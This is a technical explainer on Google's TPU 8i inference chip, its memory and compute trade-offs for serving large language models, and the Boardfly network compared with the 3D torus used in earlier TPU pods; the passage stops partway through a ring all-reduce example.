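# Google's TPU 8i inference chip and the Boardfly network that connects it

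## Why serving a large model takes many chips that talk constantly

Google designed the TPU 8i to run trained AI models. It belongs to the eighth generation of Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips Google has built for neural networks for more than a decade. Google announced it on 22 April 2026 at its Google Cloud Next conference, alongside a separate chip for training, the TPU 8t. According to Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google split the generation into two chips because it had forecast several years earlier that demand for running models would grow, though either chip can do both jobs. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, write that the 8i is also meant for post-training, which follows the main training run and in which a model often writes many trial answers and learns from their scores. Vahdat promised general availability before the end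 of 2026, but in mid-November Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed the chip as "Coming soon".

Google introduced the TPU 8i with a new network, Boardfly, which connects up to 1,152 of the chips into one system. The need for such a network is fairly recent. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), Ma and Patterson of Google write that before large language models, inference (running a trained model) usually took one chip, while training took a supercomputer. By 2023, Pope, Douglas and others at Google were working out how best to divide a large model across many TPUs under tight time limits, in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*.

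### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a user pastes in an 8,000-token contract and asks for a 1,000-token summary. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes all 8,000 tokens in parallel, so a chip that has fetched a block of weights (the numbers the model learned in training) can use it for many tokens before fetching the next block. Prefill ends with the first token of the summary. The second stage, decode, produces the other 999 tokens one at a time, because each token is part of the input used to produce the next. Each of these tokens requires its own pass through every layer of the model.

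Decode makes poor use of a fast processor. *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, explains this by the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per byte it reads from memory. Prefill multiplies matrices by matrices, which takes many operations per byte. Decode for a single user multiplies matrices by one vector, which takes very few, so it runs only as fast as the memory can deliver weights. Hardware trends have made the mismatch worse. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Because the two stages strain different parts of the machine, operators often run them on separate servers.

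Speculative decoding partly gets around the one-token rule. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the predictions in a single pass and discards the wrong ones. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that this helps because a pass takes about as long for five tokens as for one, since most of the time goes to reading the weights either way.

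A chip has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. Each layer contains an attention step, which lets a new token draw on all the earlier ones. For every earlier token, this step needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model computes once and stores in the cache. For each new token, the model then adds one entry and rereads the rest, instead of recomputing the keys and values for the whole text. The cache grows with the conversation, at a rate that depends on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, reports 516 KB per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for the lab's own DeepSeek-V3, which stores a compressed version.

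At those rates, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 52 GB and 7 GB respectively. Google's Gemini accepts a million tokens, which *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) equates to about 1,500 pages. At Llama's rate, one conversation of that length would need 516 GB for its cache alone, but a TPU 8i has 288 GB of main memory.

### Dividing one model over many chips

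A model's weights can also exceed one chip's memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. Storing them takes at least three TPU 8i chips, not counting the memory needed for users' KV caches.

Speed is a reason to use more chips than the minimum. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for any one token. A single TPU 8i, if it could hold the model, would need roughly 4.3 milliseconds to read those weights (37 GB) at its rated memory speed. Eight chips reading equal shares at the same time would need about half a millisecond. (These times are rough estimates, not Google figures, and real shares are seldom equal.) But the chips must then communicate, because none holds enough of a layer to finish it alone.

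One way to make the cut is tensor parallelism, which slices the individual weight matrices. Say a layer has to multiply a matrix W by a vector x, and there are four chips. Cut W into four blocks of columns and x into four matching pieces, and the product becomes a sum:

Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + W₄x₄

Each chip computes one term, which has the same length as the answer, and the answer is the sum of all the terms. An operation called an all-reduce adds the terms and gives every chip the total. If the four chips hold (1, 2), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1), then after the all-reduce all four hold (6, 5), and the next layer can start. All-reduce is one of several operations called collectives, in which many chips take part together.

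Tensor parallelism does not divide every part of a model evenly. Ibarra and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B, which has 32 attention query heads, or four for each of eight devices. But it has only two key-value heads, so several devices must keep copies of the same KV cache. At high load, the engineers preferred to have each device run the whole attention step for its own subset of users and to split only the rest of the model, which is much larger.

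### What one mixture-of-experts layer sends

That remainder consists mostly of experts. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each layer replaces one large block of weights with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets DeepSeek-V3 use only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. Qwen3.5 has 512 experts per layer, so splitting them evenly across eight devices puts 64 on each.

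A token's current state then has to move between chips. This state is a list of numbers, about 7,000 in DeepSeek-V3, stored on the chip that handled the token's attention step. The router selects eight of the layer's 256 experts. In the dispatch step, the chip sends a copy of the list to each selected expert and to a ninth, shared expert that processes all tokens. In the combine step, the experts return their results, and the original chip merges them into one list. That list goes on to the next layer, where the router selects experts again.

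Zhao and colleagues assume one byte per number sent to the experts and two bytes per number sent back. Each outgoing copy is then 7 KB and each result 14 KB, for a total of 189 KB per token per layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers of this kind, so generating one token moves about 11 MB between chips if all the experts it uses are on other chips.

Every chip in the group is dispatching tokens at the same moment, and each may have something different for each of the others. This pattern is an all-to-all. With four chips, and "AB" standing for the data that chip A has for chip B, it looks like this:

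| Chip | Holds before | Holds after |
|---|---|---|
| A | AA, AB, AC, AD | AA, BA, CA, DA |
| B | BA, BB, BC, BD | AB, BB, CB, DB |
| C | CA, CB, CC, CD | AC, BC, CC, DC |
| D | DA, DB, DC, DD | AD, BD, CD, DD |

Twelve of the sixteen parcels cross the network. With n chips, n(n − 1) parcels cross it, which is 56 for eight chips and more than a million for 1,024. The parcels also vary in size, because the router may send forty tokens to one expert and none to another. Engineers cannot solve this by placing chips that communicate often next to each other, because the router's choice of experts changes with every token and every layer. Gupta and Mugazambi argue for a new network on the grounds that any chip may need to reach any other.

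Not all serving software works this way. On Ironwood, the TPU generation before the 8i, the code that Ibarra and colleagues describe copies every token to every device in the group, has each device run whichever of its experts apply, and then sums the results. This makes some unnecessary transfers but avoids irregular ones. The tradeoff is reasonable with eight devices but much worse with hundreds.

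### Latency and bandwidth

Two properties of a network decide how long such an exchange takes. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives however small it is, and it includes the time to start the transfer and to cross every link on the route. To a first approximation:

time = latency + size ÷ bandwidth

Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a model could generate tokens if bandwidth were the only limit. In their example, each device holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, so dispatch and combine together move about 6 MB per layer. This takes 121 microseconds over an ordinary data-centre link of 50 GB per second. The system alternates between two batches, one computing while the other communicates, which doubles the time for each layer. The total over all 61 layers is 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits each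 user to 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB per second of Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that links 72 processors, dispatch and combine take 6.7 microseconds and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second.

According to the paper, that last number is purely theoretical, and with long contexts the attention computation usually takes more time than network communication. This limits the benefit of any improvement in communication.

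Their formula omits latency, and the omission matters more as links get faster. Suppose, for illustration, that dispatch and combine each add a fixed delay of 2 microseconds. On the slow link, the exchange grows from 121 to 125 microseconds, or by about 3%. On the fast link, it grows from 6.7 to 10.7 microseconds, or by 60%. A single 7 KB copy occupies a 900 GB-per-second link for about 8 nanoseconds, and the rest of its transit time is delay. Ma and Patterson conclude that latency matters more than bandwidth for small, frequent messages in a big network. Decode produces such messages because it handles few tokens at a time. Training moves far larger blocks of data, so it made sense for designers of earlier supercomputer networks to put bandwidth first.

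Measurements on Google's own hardware give this some support. Engineers tuning DeepSeek-V3 for TPUs found that the software ran two small collectives in each MoE layer when one was enough. Merging them saved about 80 microseconds per layer, which Ibarra and colleagues multiply by 58 layers to get 4.64 milliseconds per token. For a user who receives 50 tokens a second, that is nearly a quarter of the time each token takes. The total assumes that no other work overlapped with the delay. The 80 microseconds also include time spent starting and synchronising the operation, and a network with shorter routes can reduce only the time data spends travelling between chips.

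### Speed for one user, output for all

Operators usually group requests from many users into batches, so that one read of the weights produces a token for each user. This raises throughput, the total number of tokens a chip handles per second, and lowers the cost of each token. Batching saves less on reading the KV cache because, as imec points out, each user has a separate cache and the chip has to read them all. Each pass through the model therefore takes longer as the batch grows, and each user's text appears more slowly.

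Measurements by Ibarra and colleagues suggest that serving each user five times faster on Ironwood costs roughly five times as much per token. They ran Qwen3.5 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At 20 tokens per second for each user, a chip processed 9,364 tokens per second in total, including prompts. At 100 tokens per second for each user, they put the cost at 18.1 cents per million tokens. They give no price for the slower setting, but their other figures imply about 3.6 cents.

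A chip maker can therefore claim any of three different improvements, in speed per user, in throughput, or in the cost of one at a fixed level of the other. Time to first token, the wait before any text appears, is a separate measure. It averaged 5.4 seconds in the same test at the slower setting.

### What reasoning models and agents add

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate thoughts before its answer. Decode produces these thoughts one token at a time, like any other output. At Zhao and colleagues' ceiling of 67 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of thought would take two and a half minutes, during which the user may see nothing, compared with a little over eight seconds at 1,200 tokens per second. Each token also stays in the KV cache, which makes the next one slightly slower to produce.

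Agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, make model calls in sequence. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, describe a main agent that breaks a goal into tasks and hands them to specialised agents. When one call needs the result of another, their delays add up. Twenty successive calls that generate 500 tokens each take as long to decode as one call that generates 10,000, and each call also needs its own prefill. Calls that run in parallel add to the load on the chips but do not lengthen the sequence. Between calls, an agent may also search the web or run a program. That work runs largely on ordinary processors, and a faster network between TPUs does not shorten it.

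## What is inside the TPU 8i

A TPU 8i is a package of several dies (separate pieces of silicon) mounted close together. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the package contains two compute dies for arithmetic, eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and an I/O die for traffic to other chips. Two more pieces at the upper corners may be there only to stiffen the package. The I/O die also holds the Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE), which carries out parts of collectives in hardware.

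Each compute die has one TensorCore, built around a large grid of multipliers. Numbers enter at the edge of the grid and pass from one multiplier to the next, so a single read from memory supplies many multiplications. Data travels from the HBM to the grid through SRAM, a far smaller and faster memory on the compute dies, which Google also calls Vmem. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that the compiler plans these transfers before the program runs. A KV cache therefore stays in SRAM only if the software reserves room for it, whereas an ordinary processor has circuits that automatically control what stays in its fast memory.

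The table compares the TPU 8i with its predecessor, Ironwood, and with the training chip of the same generation. The eighth-generation figures come mainly from Gupta and Mugazambi and Vahdat, and most of the Ironwood figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training and serving | Training | Serving and post-training |
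| TensorCores | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Peak arithmetic | 4.6 petaflops (FP8) | 12.6 petaflops (FP4) | 10.1 petaflops (FP4) |
| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7,380 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 9.6 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Host processor | x86, one per four chips | Axion | Axion, one per two chips |
| Network | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |

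Google calls the direct links between TPUs the Inter-Chip Interconnect (ICI). The 8i's ICI bandwidth is 19.2 terabits per second, or 2,400 GB per second. Google Cloud's figure for Ironwood counts both directions. If the 8i figure does too, the chip can send 1,200 GB per second while receiving as much. The rate in each direction is about a seventh of the speed of the chip's HBM.

The host processor is an ordinary CPU that turns text into tokens, groups requests into batches and starts work on the TPUs. StorageReview points out that this work grows with the number of simultaneous requests, regardless of model size, and that the TPUs sit idle if the host falls behind. Earlier TPUs used x86 processors from other companies, but the eighth generation uses Axion, an Arm-based processor that Google designed. Vahdat says Google also doubled the number of hosts per server. ServeTheHome's *Google’s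 TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Google's talk at the Hot Chips industry conference, gives a ratio of two TPUs to one Axion, which is consistent with Vahdat's statement.

### Who designed and made it

Google appears to have split the design with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) says that Google designs the compute die, MediaTek provides the I/O die, and Google buys the HBM itself. Previously, Broadcom supplied the complete chip, including the HBM, which it marked up by 15% to 20%. Counterpoint is describing the "TPU v8t (Zebrafish)", but StorageReview uses that codename for the 8i. heise online and Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* both link MediaTek to the 8i and Broadcom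 to the 8t, but neither presents MediaTek's role as confirmed.

TSMC manufactures the TPU 8i, but sources disagree about the process. heise online writes that TSMC apparently makes at least the compute dies on its 2-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware puts both chips on the older 3-nanometre family, as does a report relayed by the market-research firm TrendForce, which said mass production was expected to start in the third quarter of 2026. Gupta and Mugazambi's technical description does not name a process. Sources agree that the memory is HBM3E. Tom's Hardware interprets the choice of HBM3E over the newer, faster HBM4 as a deliberate way to reduce costs and improve manufacturing yield.

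### Four-bit arithmetic

The headline figure of 10.1 petaflops, or about 10 million billion operations per second, applies to FP4 numbers. An FP4 number has four bits, so it can take only 16 values, compared with 256 for the eight-bit FP8. Software commonly limits the rounding errors by storing a scaling factor with each small block of weights.

An FP4 weight takes half as many bytes as an FP8 weight, so more weights fit in memory and each takes half as long to read. DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of weights would shrink to about 336 GB, which two TPU 8i chips could hold. The grid can also multiply FP4 numbers faster than FP8 numbers, and on the 8t it does so at twice the rate, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. The smaller size matters more than the faster arithmetic during decode, when memory limits speed. Ibarra and colleagues note that FP4 loses some quality compared with FP8. Ironwood has no native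 FP4 arithmetic.

The 8i's FP8 speed is less clear. Creative Strategies' *Google's TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck* repeats a Google comparison in which FP8 compute per pod rises from 1.2 exaflops, for 256 Ironwood chips, to 11.6 exaflops, for 1,152 TPU 8i chips. That works out to 10.1 petaflops per 8i, exactly Google's FP4 figure. Either the 8i runs both formats at the same speed, or the comparison is mislabeled. If the 8i runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, as the 8t does, its FP8 speed is only about 5 petaflops, roughly 9% above Ironwood's. FP8 speed matters most for prefill, which is usually limited by arithmetic.

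### Why a serving chip needs more memory

According to ServeTheHome, Google's speakers at Hot Chips said that inference needs more HBM, and more SRAM, for each unit of arithmetic. By Google's specifications, the 8i has 28.5 GB of HBM and 38 MB of SRAM per petaflop, and the 8t has 17 GB and 10 MB. The speakers showed the audience two unlabelled chips, one with six HBM stacks and the other with eight, and asked which was for inference. Most people correctly chose the one with eight. heise online gives the 8t only four stacks, but six fits its capacity better, because at 36 GB per stack, six make the 8t's 216 GB and eight make the 8i's 288 GB.

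At peak speed, the 8i performs about 1,170 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. An FP4 weight occupies half a byte and needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so each byte of weights needs four operations per token. The chip must therefore use each weight it reads for about 290 tokens before arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth limits its speed. For the 8t, the number is about 480. Training processes thousands of tokens together, but decode processes only one per user at a time.

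Mixture-of-experts models raise the requirement further. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so each expert receives, on average, one token in 32. To give each expert 290 tokens, a system would have to generate text for more than 9,000 users at once. With fewer users, the multipliers in the expert layers are idle part of the time, and adding more multipliers would not speed up the answers.

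### Reading the whole memory takes 33 milliseconds

An 8i needs 33 milliseconds to read its entire HBM once (288 GB at 8,601 GB per second). Ironwood needs 26 milliseconds, because the 8i has 50% more capacity but only 17% more bandwidth. If an operator fills the 8i's memory with data that every pass must read, each pass will take longer than on a full Ironwood.

In DeepSeek-V3, for example, the KV cache stores 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to the 70 KB per token that Zhao and colleagues report. At one byte, it comes to about 35 KB, and the earlier example of an 8,000-token contract and a 1,000-token summary would need 316 MB.

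If eight TPU 8i chips share the model at one byte per weight, each holds 84 GB of weights and has 204 GB left, enough for about 645 such conversations. With so many users, nearly every expert is in use, so each pass has to read everything in memory. That takes at least 33 milliseconds, so no user can receive more than 30 tokens per second.

To generate 100 tokens per second, a pass must finish within 10 milliseconds, and the chip can read 86 GB in that time. The weights take up 84 GB of that, which leaves 2 GB for the caches of six conversations per chip. Most of the HBM has to stay empty or hold data that the pass does not read. But if 64 chips share the model, each reads only 10.5 GB of weights and has time to read the caches of nearly 240 conversations.

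These figures are upper limits set by memory bandwidth alone. Arithmetic and communication would lower them, and communication would reduce the 64-chip system's figure more because its chips have to exchange tokens across a larger group in every layer. But the figures show how a good network makes memory more useful, because each chip spends less time rereading weights when more chips can share a model without long delays.

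### What fits in 384 MB

Vahdat writes that pairing HBM with tripled SRAM means "keeping a model's active working set entirely on-chip", and that Google sized the SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models in production. Gupta and Mugazambi say only that the SRAM can hold a larger KV cache than before. SRAM is attractive because it supplies data faster than HBM, roughly ten times as fast by StorageReview's estimate.

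At 35 KB per token, the 384 MB of SRAM can hold the KV cache for about 11,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V3. That is enough for one user's contract and summary, but not for a second user's as well. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens of thought, those alone would nearly fill the SRAM, without counting the prompt. The limit is lower for models that don't compress their cache as DeepSeek-V3 does. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1,500 tokens at one byte per number.

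Even these numbers assume that the SRAM holds nothing else, but in practice it must also hold intermediate results and weights on their way to the multipliers. In its guidance for Ironwood, Google Cloud warns that SRAM often limits the size of the blocks a program can work on. The two compute dies may also split the SRAM between them. If each has half, a conversation longer than about 5,500 tokens must either spread over both dies or spill into HBM.

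Vahdat does not define "active working set", and the claim is easier to defend if the term covers only the layer being computed. A model works through its layers in order, and one layer of DeepSeek-V3 needs only 576 bytes of cache per token, so the SRAM could hold a single layer's cache for more than 600,000 tokens. But each of the 61 layers has its own cache, and generating a token uses all of them. Unless all 61 caches fit in the SRAM at once, the chip has to fetch most of the data from HBM for every new token, even if each layer's cache is on the chip while that layer runs.

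The possible saving is also small in absolute terms. An 8i can read 384 MB from HBM in 45 microseconds, so keeping that much data permanently in SRAM saves at most 45 microseconds per pass. In the example with a 10-millisecond pass, this is less than half of one per cent. (SRAM can still help in other ways, for instance by giving the compiler more room to fetch data before the multipliers need it.)

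The saving matters more when many chips serve a few users at high speed. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 GB of weights for one token, or 580 MB per chip when they are divided evenly over 64 chips. Reading 580 MB takes 67 microseconds, so saving 45 microseconds would be substantial. But the software cannot predict which experts to keep in SRAM, so only the KV cache and the weights that every token uses are sure to be worth the space.

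Chips can pool their SRAM, but how much this helps depends on how they divide the cache. There are three ways to do it:

- **By user.** Each chip keeps the whole cache of its own users, as in the arrangement that Ibarra and colleagues preferred at high load. The chips need not communicate during attention, but the limit of 11,000 tokens then applies to all of one chip's users together.
- **By attention head.** This gains nothing for DeepSeek-V3. All its heads read the same compressed cache, so every chip would need a full copy.
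- **By position in the text.** Each chip stores one stretch of the conversation, and the chips combine their partial results before the layer can continue. A million-token conversation takes up 35 GB and would need the entire SRAM of 92 chips, with an extra exchange between them in each of the 61 layers for every new token.

A full pod of 1,152 chips has 442 GB of SRAM. DeepSeek-V3's weights would fit in it at FP4, with roughly 100 GB to spare, but not at one byte each. Such a pod could in principle run the model with very little use of HBM. But it would use all 1,152 chips for one copy of a model that fits in the HBM of two, and it would depend on the network at every layer.

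### Two chips in one package: the TPU 8i Max

Google announced the 8i Max, a larger version for long contexts, less than seven months after announcing the 8i. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presented it on 9 November together with the 8tx, a version of the training chip for confidential data. The 8i Max combines two 8i chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Doubling the 8i's specifications would give about 20.2 petaflops at FP4, 768 MB of SRAM and 17.2 TB per second of HBM bandwidth. Google Cloud says the 8i Max fits twice the silicon into the existing rack space.

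The HBM capacity of the 8i Max is uncertain. Dotson reports that the 8i Max doubles the HBM, but Google's product page lists only a doubling of HBM bandwidth. If each of the two chips keeps its eight stacks, the package has 576 GB.

Dotson presents the 8i Max as the chip for cases where memory is the bottleneck. It puts more memory in one place but has the same balance between memory and arithmetic as the 8i. Reading all 576 GB of HBM would still take 33 milliseconds. The SRAM would hold about 22,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V3's cache, far short of a 100,000-token conversation.

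The gain is more likely to come from shorter distances. Holding the million-token cache in SRAM would take 46 packages instead of the 92 the ordinary 8i needs, and if the chips work in pairs, half of the chip-to-chip boundaries would lie inside a package. Links inside a package can be much faster than links between packages. Google Cloud says the connection between Ironwood's two compute dies is six times as fast as an ICI link along one dimension of the torus. How much the 8i Max benefits depends on the connection between its two chips and on the network outside the package, which Tom's Hardware lists as not stated.

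## Network diameter and the 3D torus of earlier TPUs

Google's case for Boardfly rests largely on the distance between chips. In earlier TPU systems, Google linked the chips in a torus, a grid in which each chip links directly only to its neighbours, so a message to any other chip has to pass through the chips in between. Engineers measure distance in such a network by treating it as a graph, with each chip as a point and each link as a line between two points.

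### Eight chips in a ring

In a ring of eight chips, numbered 0 to 7, each chip has two links, so its degree is 2. A message from chip 0 to chip 1 crosses one link, which is one hop. A message from chip 0 to chip 3 takes three hops, because chips 1 and 2 have to pass it on. Chip 5 is also three hops from chip 0, going the other way around the ring.

The farthest chip from chip 0 is chip 4, at four hops in either direction. A network's diameter is the number of hops on the shortest route between its two most distant chips, so this ring has a diameter of four. The seven other chips are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 hops from chip 0, an average of about 2.3.

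Bisection, a measure of capacity, is the smallest number of links one must cut to split the network into two equal halves. For the ring it is two, so all traffic between the halves must share two links. Without the link between chips 7 and 0, the ring would be a line with a diameter of seven and a bisection of one.

### Adding dimensions

Distances in a ring grow quickly with its size, and a ring of 64 chips has a diameter of 32 hops. A 2D torus arranges the same 64 chips in an 8 × 8 grid and closes every row and column into a ring. A message travels along its row to its destination's column and then along that column, taking at most four hops along each. A 3D torus stacks several grids and also connects the chips at the same position in each grid into a ring.

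| 64 chips as | Links per chip | Diameter | Average distance | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 32 | 16.3 | 2 |
| 8 × 8 torus | 4 | 8 | 4.1 | 16 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 torus | 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 32 |

For a 3D torus with sides a, b and c, the formula is:

diameter = ⌊a/2⌋ + ⌊b/2⌋ + ⌊c/2⌋

The brackets mean "round down". Krause (2026) gives a short proof in *Shiftfly*, a preprint that proposes a way to extend Boardfly to larger systems. The distance between two chips is the sum of their distances along the three sides, and all three can be at their maximum at once.

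Gupta and Mugazambi apply the formula to 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus and get a diameter of 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops, which they compare with Boardfly's seven. A full Boardfly pod has 1,152 chips, but a torus with that many chips, arranged as 8 × 12 × 12, also has a diameter of 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 hops.

Along a side of even length, the average distance is a quarter of the side, so the average route in the 8 × 8 × 16 torus is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 hops, half the longest. From any chip, only one of the other 1,023 is 16 hops away, and only 63 are more than 12 hops away. But an all-to-all finishes only when the last data arrives, so a few long routes can delay every chip.

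The diameter of a cubic torus grows with the cube root of the number of chips, because a torus with side s has s³ chips and a diameter of about 1.5 × s hops. An eightfold increase from 512 chips (8 × 8 × 8) to 4,096 (16 × 16 × 16) therefore only doubles the diameter, from 12 hops to 24. The diameter of a square 2D torus grows with the square root of the number of chips, and 4,096 chips in a 64 × 64 torus would be up to 64 hops apart.

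### The torus from TPU v2 to TPU 8t

Google has used torus networks since the 2017 TPU v2, its first chip for training. Its pods, the largest systems it builds from directly linked chips, have since grown from 256 chips to 9,600.

| TPU | Chips per pod | Shape | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 256 | 16 × 16 | 16 |
| v3 | 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 32 |
| v4 | 4,096 | 16 × 16 × 16 | 24 |
| v5e, v6e | 256 | 16 × 16 | 16 |
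| v5p | 8,960 | 16 × 20 × 28 (inferred) | 32 |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 16 × 24 × 24 (inferred) | 32 |
| 8t | 9,600 | 20 × 20 × 24 (inferred) | 32 |

The shapes for v5p and Ironwood follow from figures in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective by Google engineers. The paper gives Ironwood's bisection bandwidth as 76,800 GB per second and the speed of one link as 100 GB per second, so 768 links cross the bisection. Cutting a torus in half across its longest side severs two links in every ring along that side, so there are 384 such rings. The pod has 9,216 chips, so the longest side is 9,216 ÷ 384 = 24 chips. Google builds these pods from cubes with four chips to a side, so the only other sides that fit are 16 and 24.

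The shape for the 8t is less certain because it depends on Google still using the same cubes and arranging 150 of them as compactly as possible. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (Green, Yuki and Thottethodi, 2026) says that Google still uses these cubes. Krause estimates a diameter of about 33.

Few jobs span these distances, because most use only a slice of a pod. The largest single slice of v5p that Google Cloud lists has 6,144 chips and a diameter of 28. On one day in November 2022, about 80% of the slices in use on TPU v4 had no side longer than eight chips, so their diameter was at most 12. A single 64-chip cube has a diameter of six hops, compared with seven for a full Boardfly pod, so any advantage Boardfly has over the torus depends on spreading a model over many more than 64 chips.

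Those usage figures come from Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, the main technical account of Google's 3D torus. Several years before Boardfly, the designers of TPU v4 were already worried about all-to-all traffic. They had quadrupled the size of the pod, and a 2D torus that large might have too little bisection bandwidth. Recommendation models, which choose adverts and videos, create all-to-all traffic because their huge lookup tables are spread over many chips, and each chip constantly fetches entries from the others. The bisection bandwidth of a 2D torus grows with the square root of the number of chips, and that of a 3D torus with the two-thirds power. For the same number of chips, TPU v4 had two to four times the bisection bandwidth of v3, and the lookups ran 1.1 to 2 times as fast.

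### Joining cubes with mirrors

Each TPU v4 rack holds one cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, which copper cables connect into a grid without closed rings. Sixteen links leave each of the cube's six faces, and these 96 links continue as optical fibres to a set of optical circuit switches (OCSs). An OCS uses tiny movable mirrors to direct light from one fibre into another. It sets up a fixed path and does not read the data, so crossing it does not count as an extra hop. The mirrors can set up a new path in milliseconds.

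A pod of 64 cubes has 48 of these switches, one for each pair of opposite positions on a cube's faces. One switch, for example, receives the fibres from the top left corner of the left and right faces of all 64 cubes, or 128 fibres in total. If a job needs only cube P, the switch joins P's right-hand fibre to its left-hand fibre, which closes a ring of four chips. If a job needs cubes P and Q side by side, the switch joins P's right to Q's left and Q's right to P's left, which makes a ring of eight. The other 15 switches for that direction do the same.

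P and Q can be anywhere in the pod without anyone having to move a cable. Jouppi and colleagues report that the whole optical system, including fibres, accounts for less than 5% of the pod's cost and less than 3% of its power.

### Working around failures

The switches also make large pods practical, because hardware failures are routine at this size. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah et al., 2024), a paper on running TPU v4 pods, reports that 0.08% of the machines fail on an average day. A pod has 1,024 machines with four chips each, so a little under one machine fails per day. Training usually needs every chip in the job to work at once. If each machine were available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 1,024 would be available together only 36% of the time.

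In the fixed grids of TPU v2 and v3, a job also needed adjacent working chips. With TPU v4, the control software picks any healthy cubes and sets the mirrors to join them. When a machine fails, a different cube replaces the broken one and the job restarts from its last saved state. Ironwood's pod size reflects the need for spare cubes, according to the retrospective by Jouppi and colleagues. Its 144 cubes can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each, with 16 cubes to spare.

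A broken switch is a bigger problem, because every cube loses a link at the same position. Messages normally travel along one dimension at a time, on routes the software sets when the job starts. To avoid a missing link, a message first takes one hop sideways into a neighbouring row and then continues as usual. In tests by Zu and colleagues, a single failed switch slowed nine training jobs by 0.5% to 8.6%. With both methods in use, the pods were available 99.98% of the time.

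### The twisted torus

Because the mirrors determine where the rings close, software can also change those connections. In a plain 8 × 8 × 16 torus, a message that leaves the end of a short row re-enters at the start of the same row, but in a twisted torus it re-enters at the start of a row eight places further along the long side. The link that closes the row therefore also carries the message halfway along the longest dimension, without adding a hop.

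With the offsets that Zu and colleagues give, twisting reduces the diameter of the 8 × 8 × 16 torus from 16 hops to 12, and the average distance from about eight hops to about seven. Google advertises a 56% reduction in diameter by comparing Boardfly's seven hops with the untwisted torus. Compared with the twisted torus, the reduction is 42%. Twisting works only when the sides are in the ratio 1:1:2 or 1:2:2, so the 8 × 12 × 12 torus cannot be twisted this way.

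Twisting also increases throughput. Jouppi and colleagues measured all-to-all exchanges of large messages on TPU v4 and found that the twisted torus moved 1.63 times as much data per second as the regular torus on a 4 × 4 × 8 slice, and 1.31 times as much on a 4 × 8 × 8 slice. Among slices of at least one full cube in the 2022 sample, 40% were twisted tori.

Green and colleagues argue that even these leave capacity unused. They used an optimisation program to choose the connections between cubes, keeping the wiring inside each cube fixed and the limits on the switches the same. In simulation, the resulting irregular network completed all-to-all exchanges 1.6 times as fast as the best torus. Some of the torus's weakness in all-to-all traffic therefore comes from how Google sets the switches' mirrors.

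### Why training suits a torus

In a common form of training, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. It then computes a gradient, a list with one adjustment for every weight. Before the next step, the chips have to add up their gradients with an all-reduce.

A ring can do this without any long-distance messages. Say chips A, B, C and D each cut their gradient into four pieces. At every step, each chip sends one piece to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own version of that piece:

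| Step | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to D | D sends to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Piece 1: A | Piece 2: B | Piece 3: C | Piece 4: D |
| 2 | Piece 4: D+A | Piece 1: A+B | Piece 2: B+C | Piece 3: C+D |
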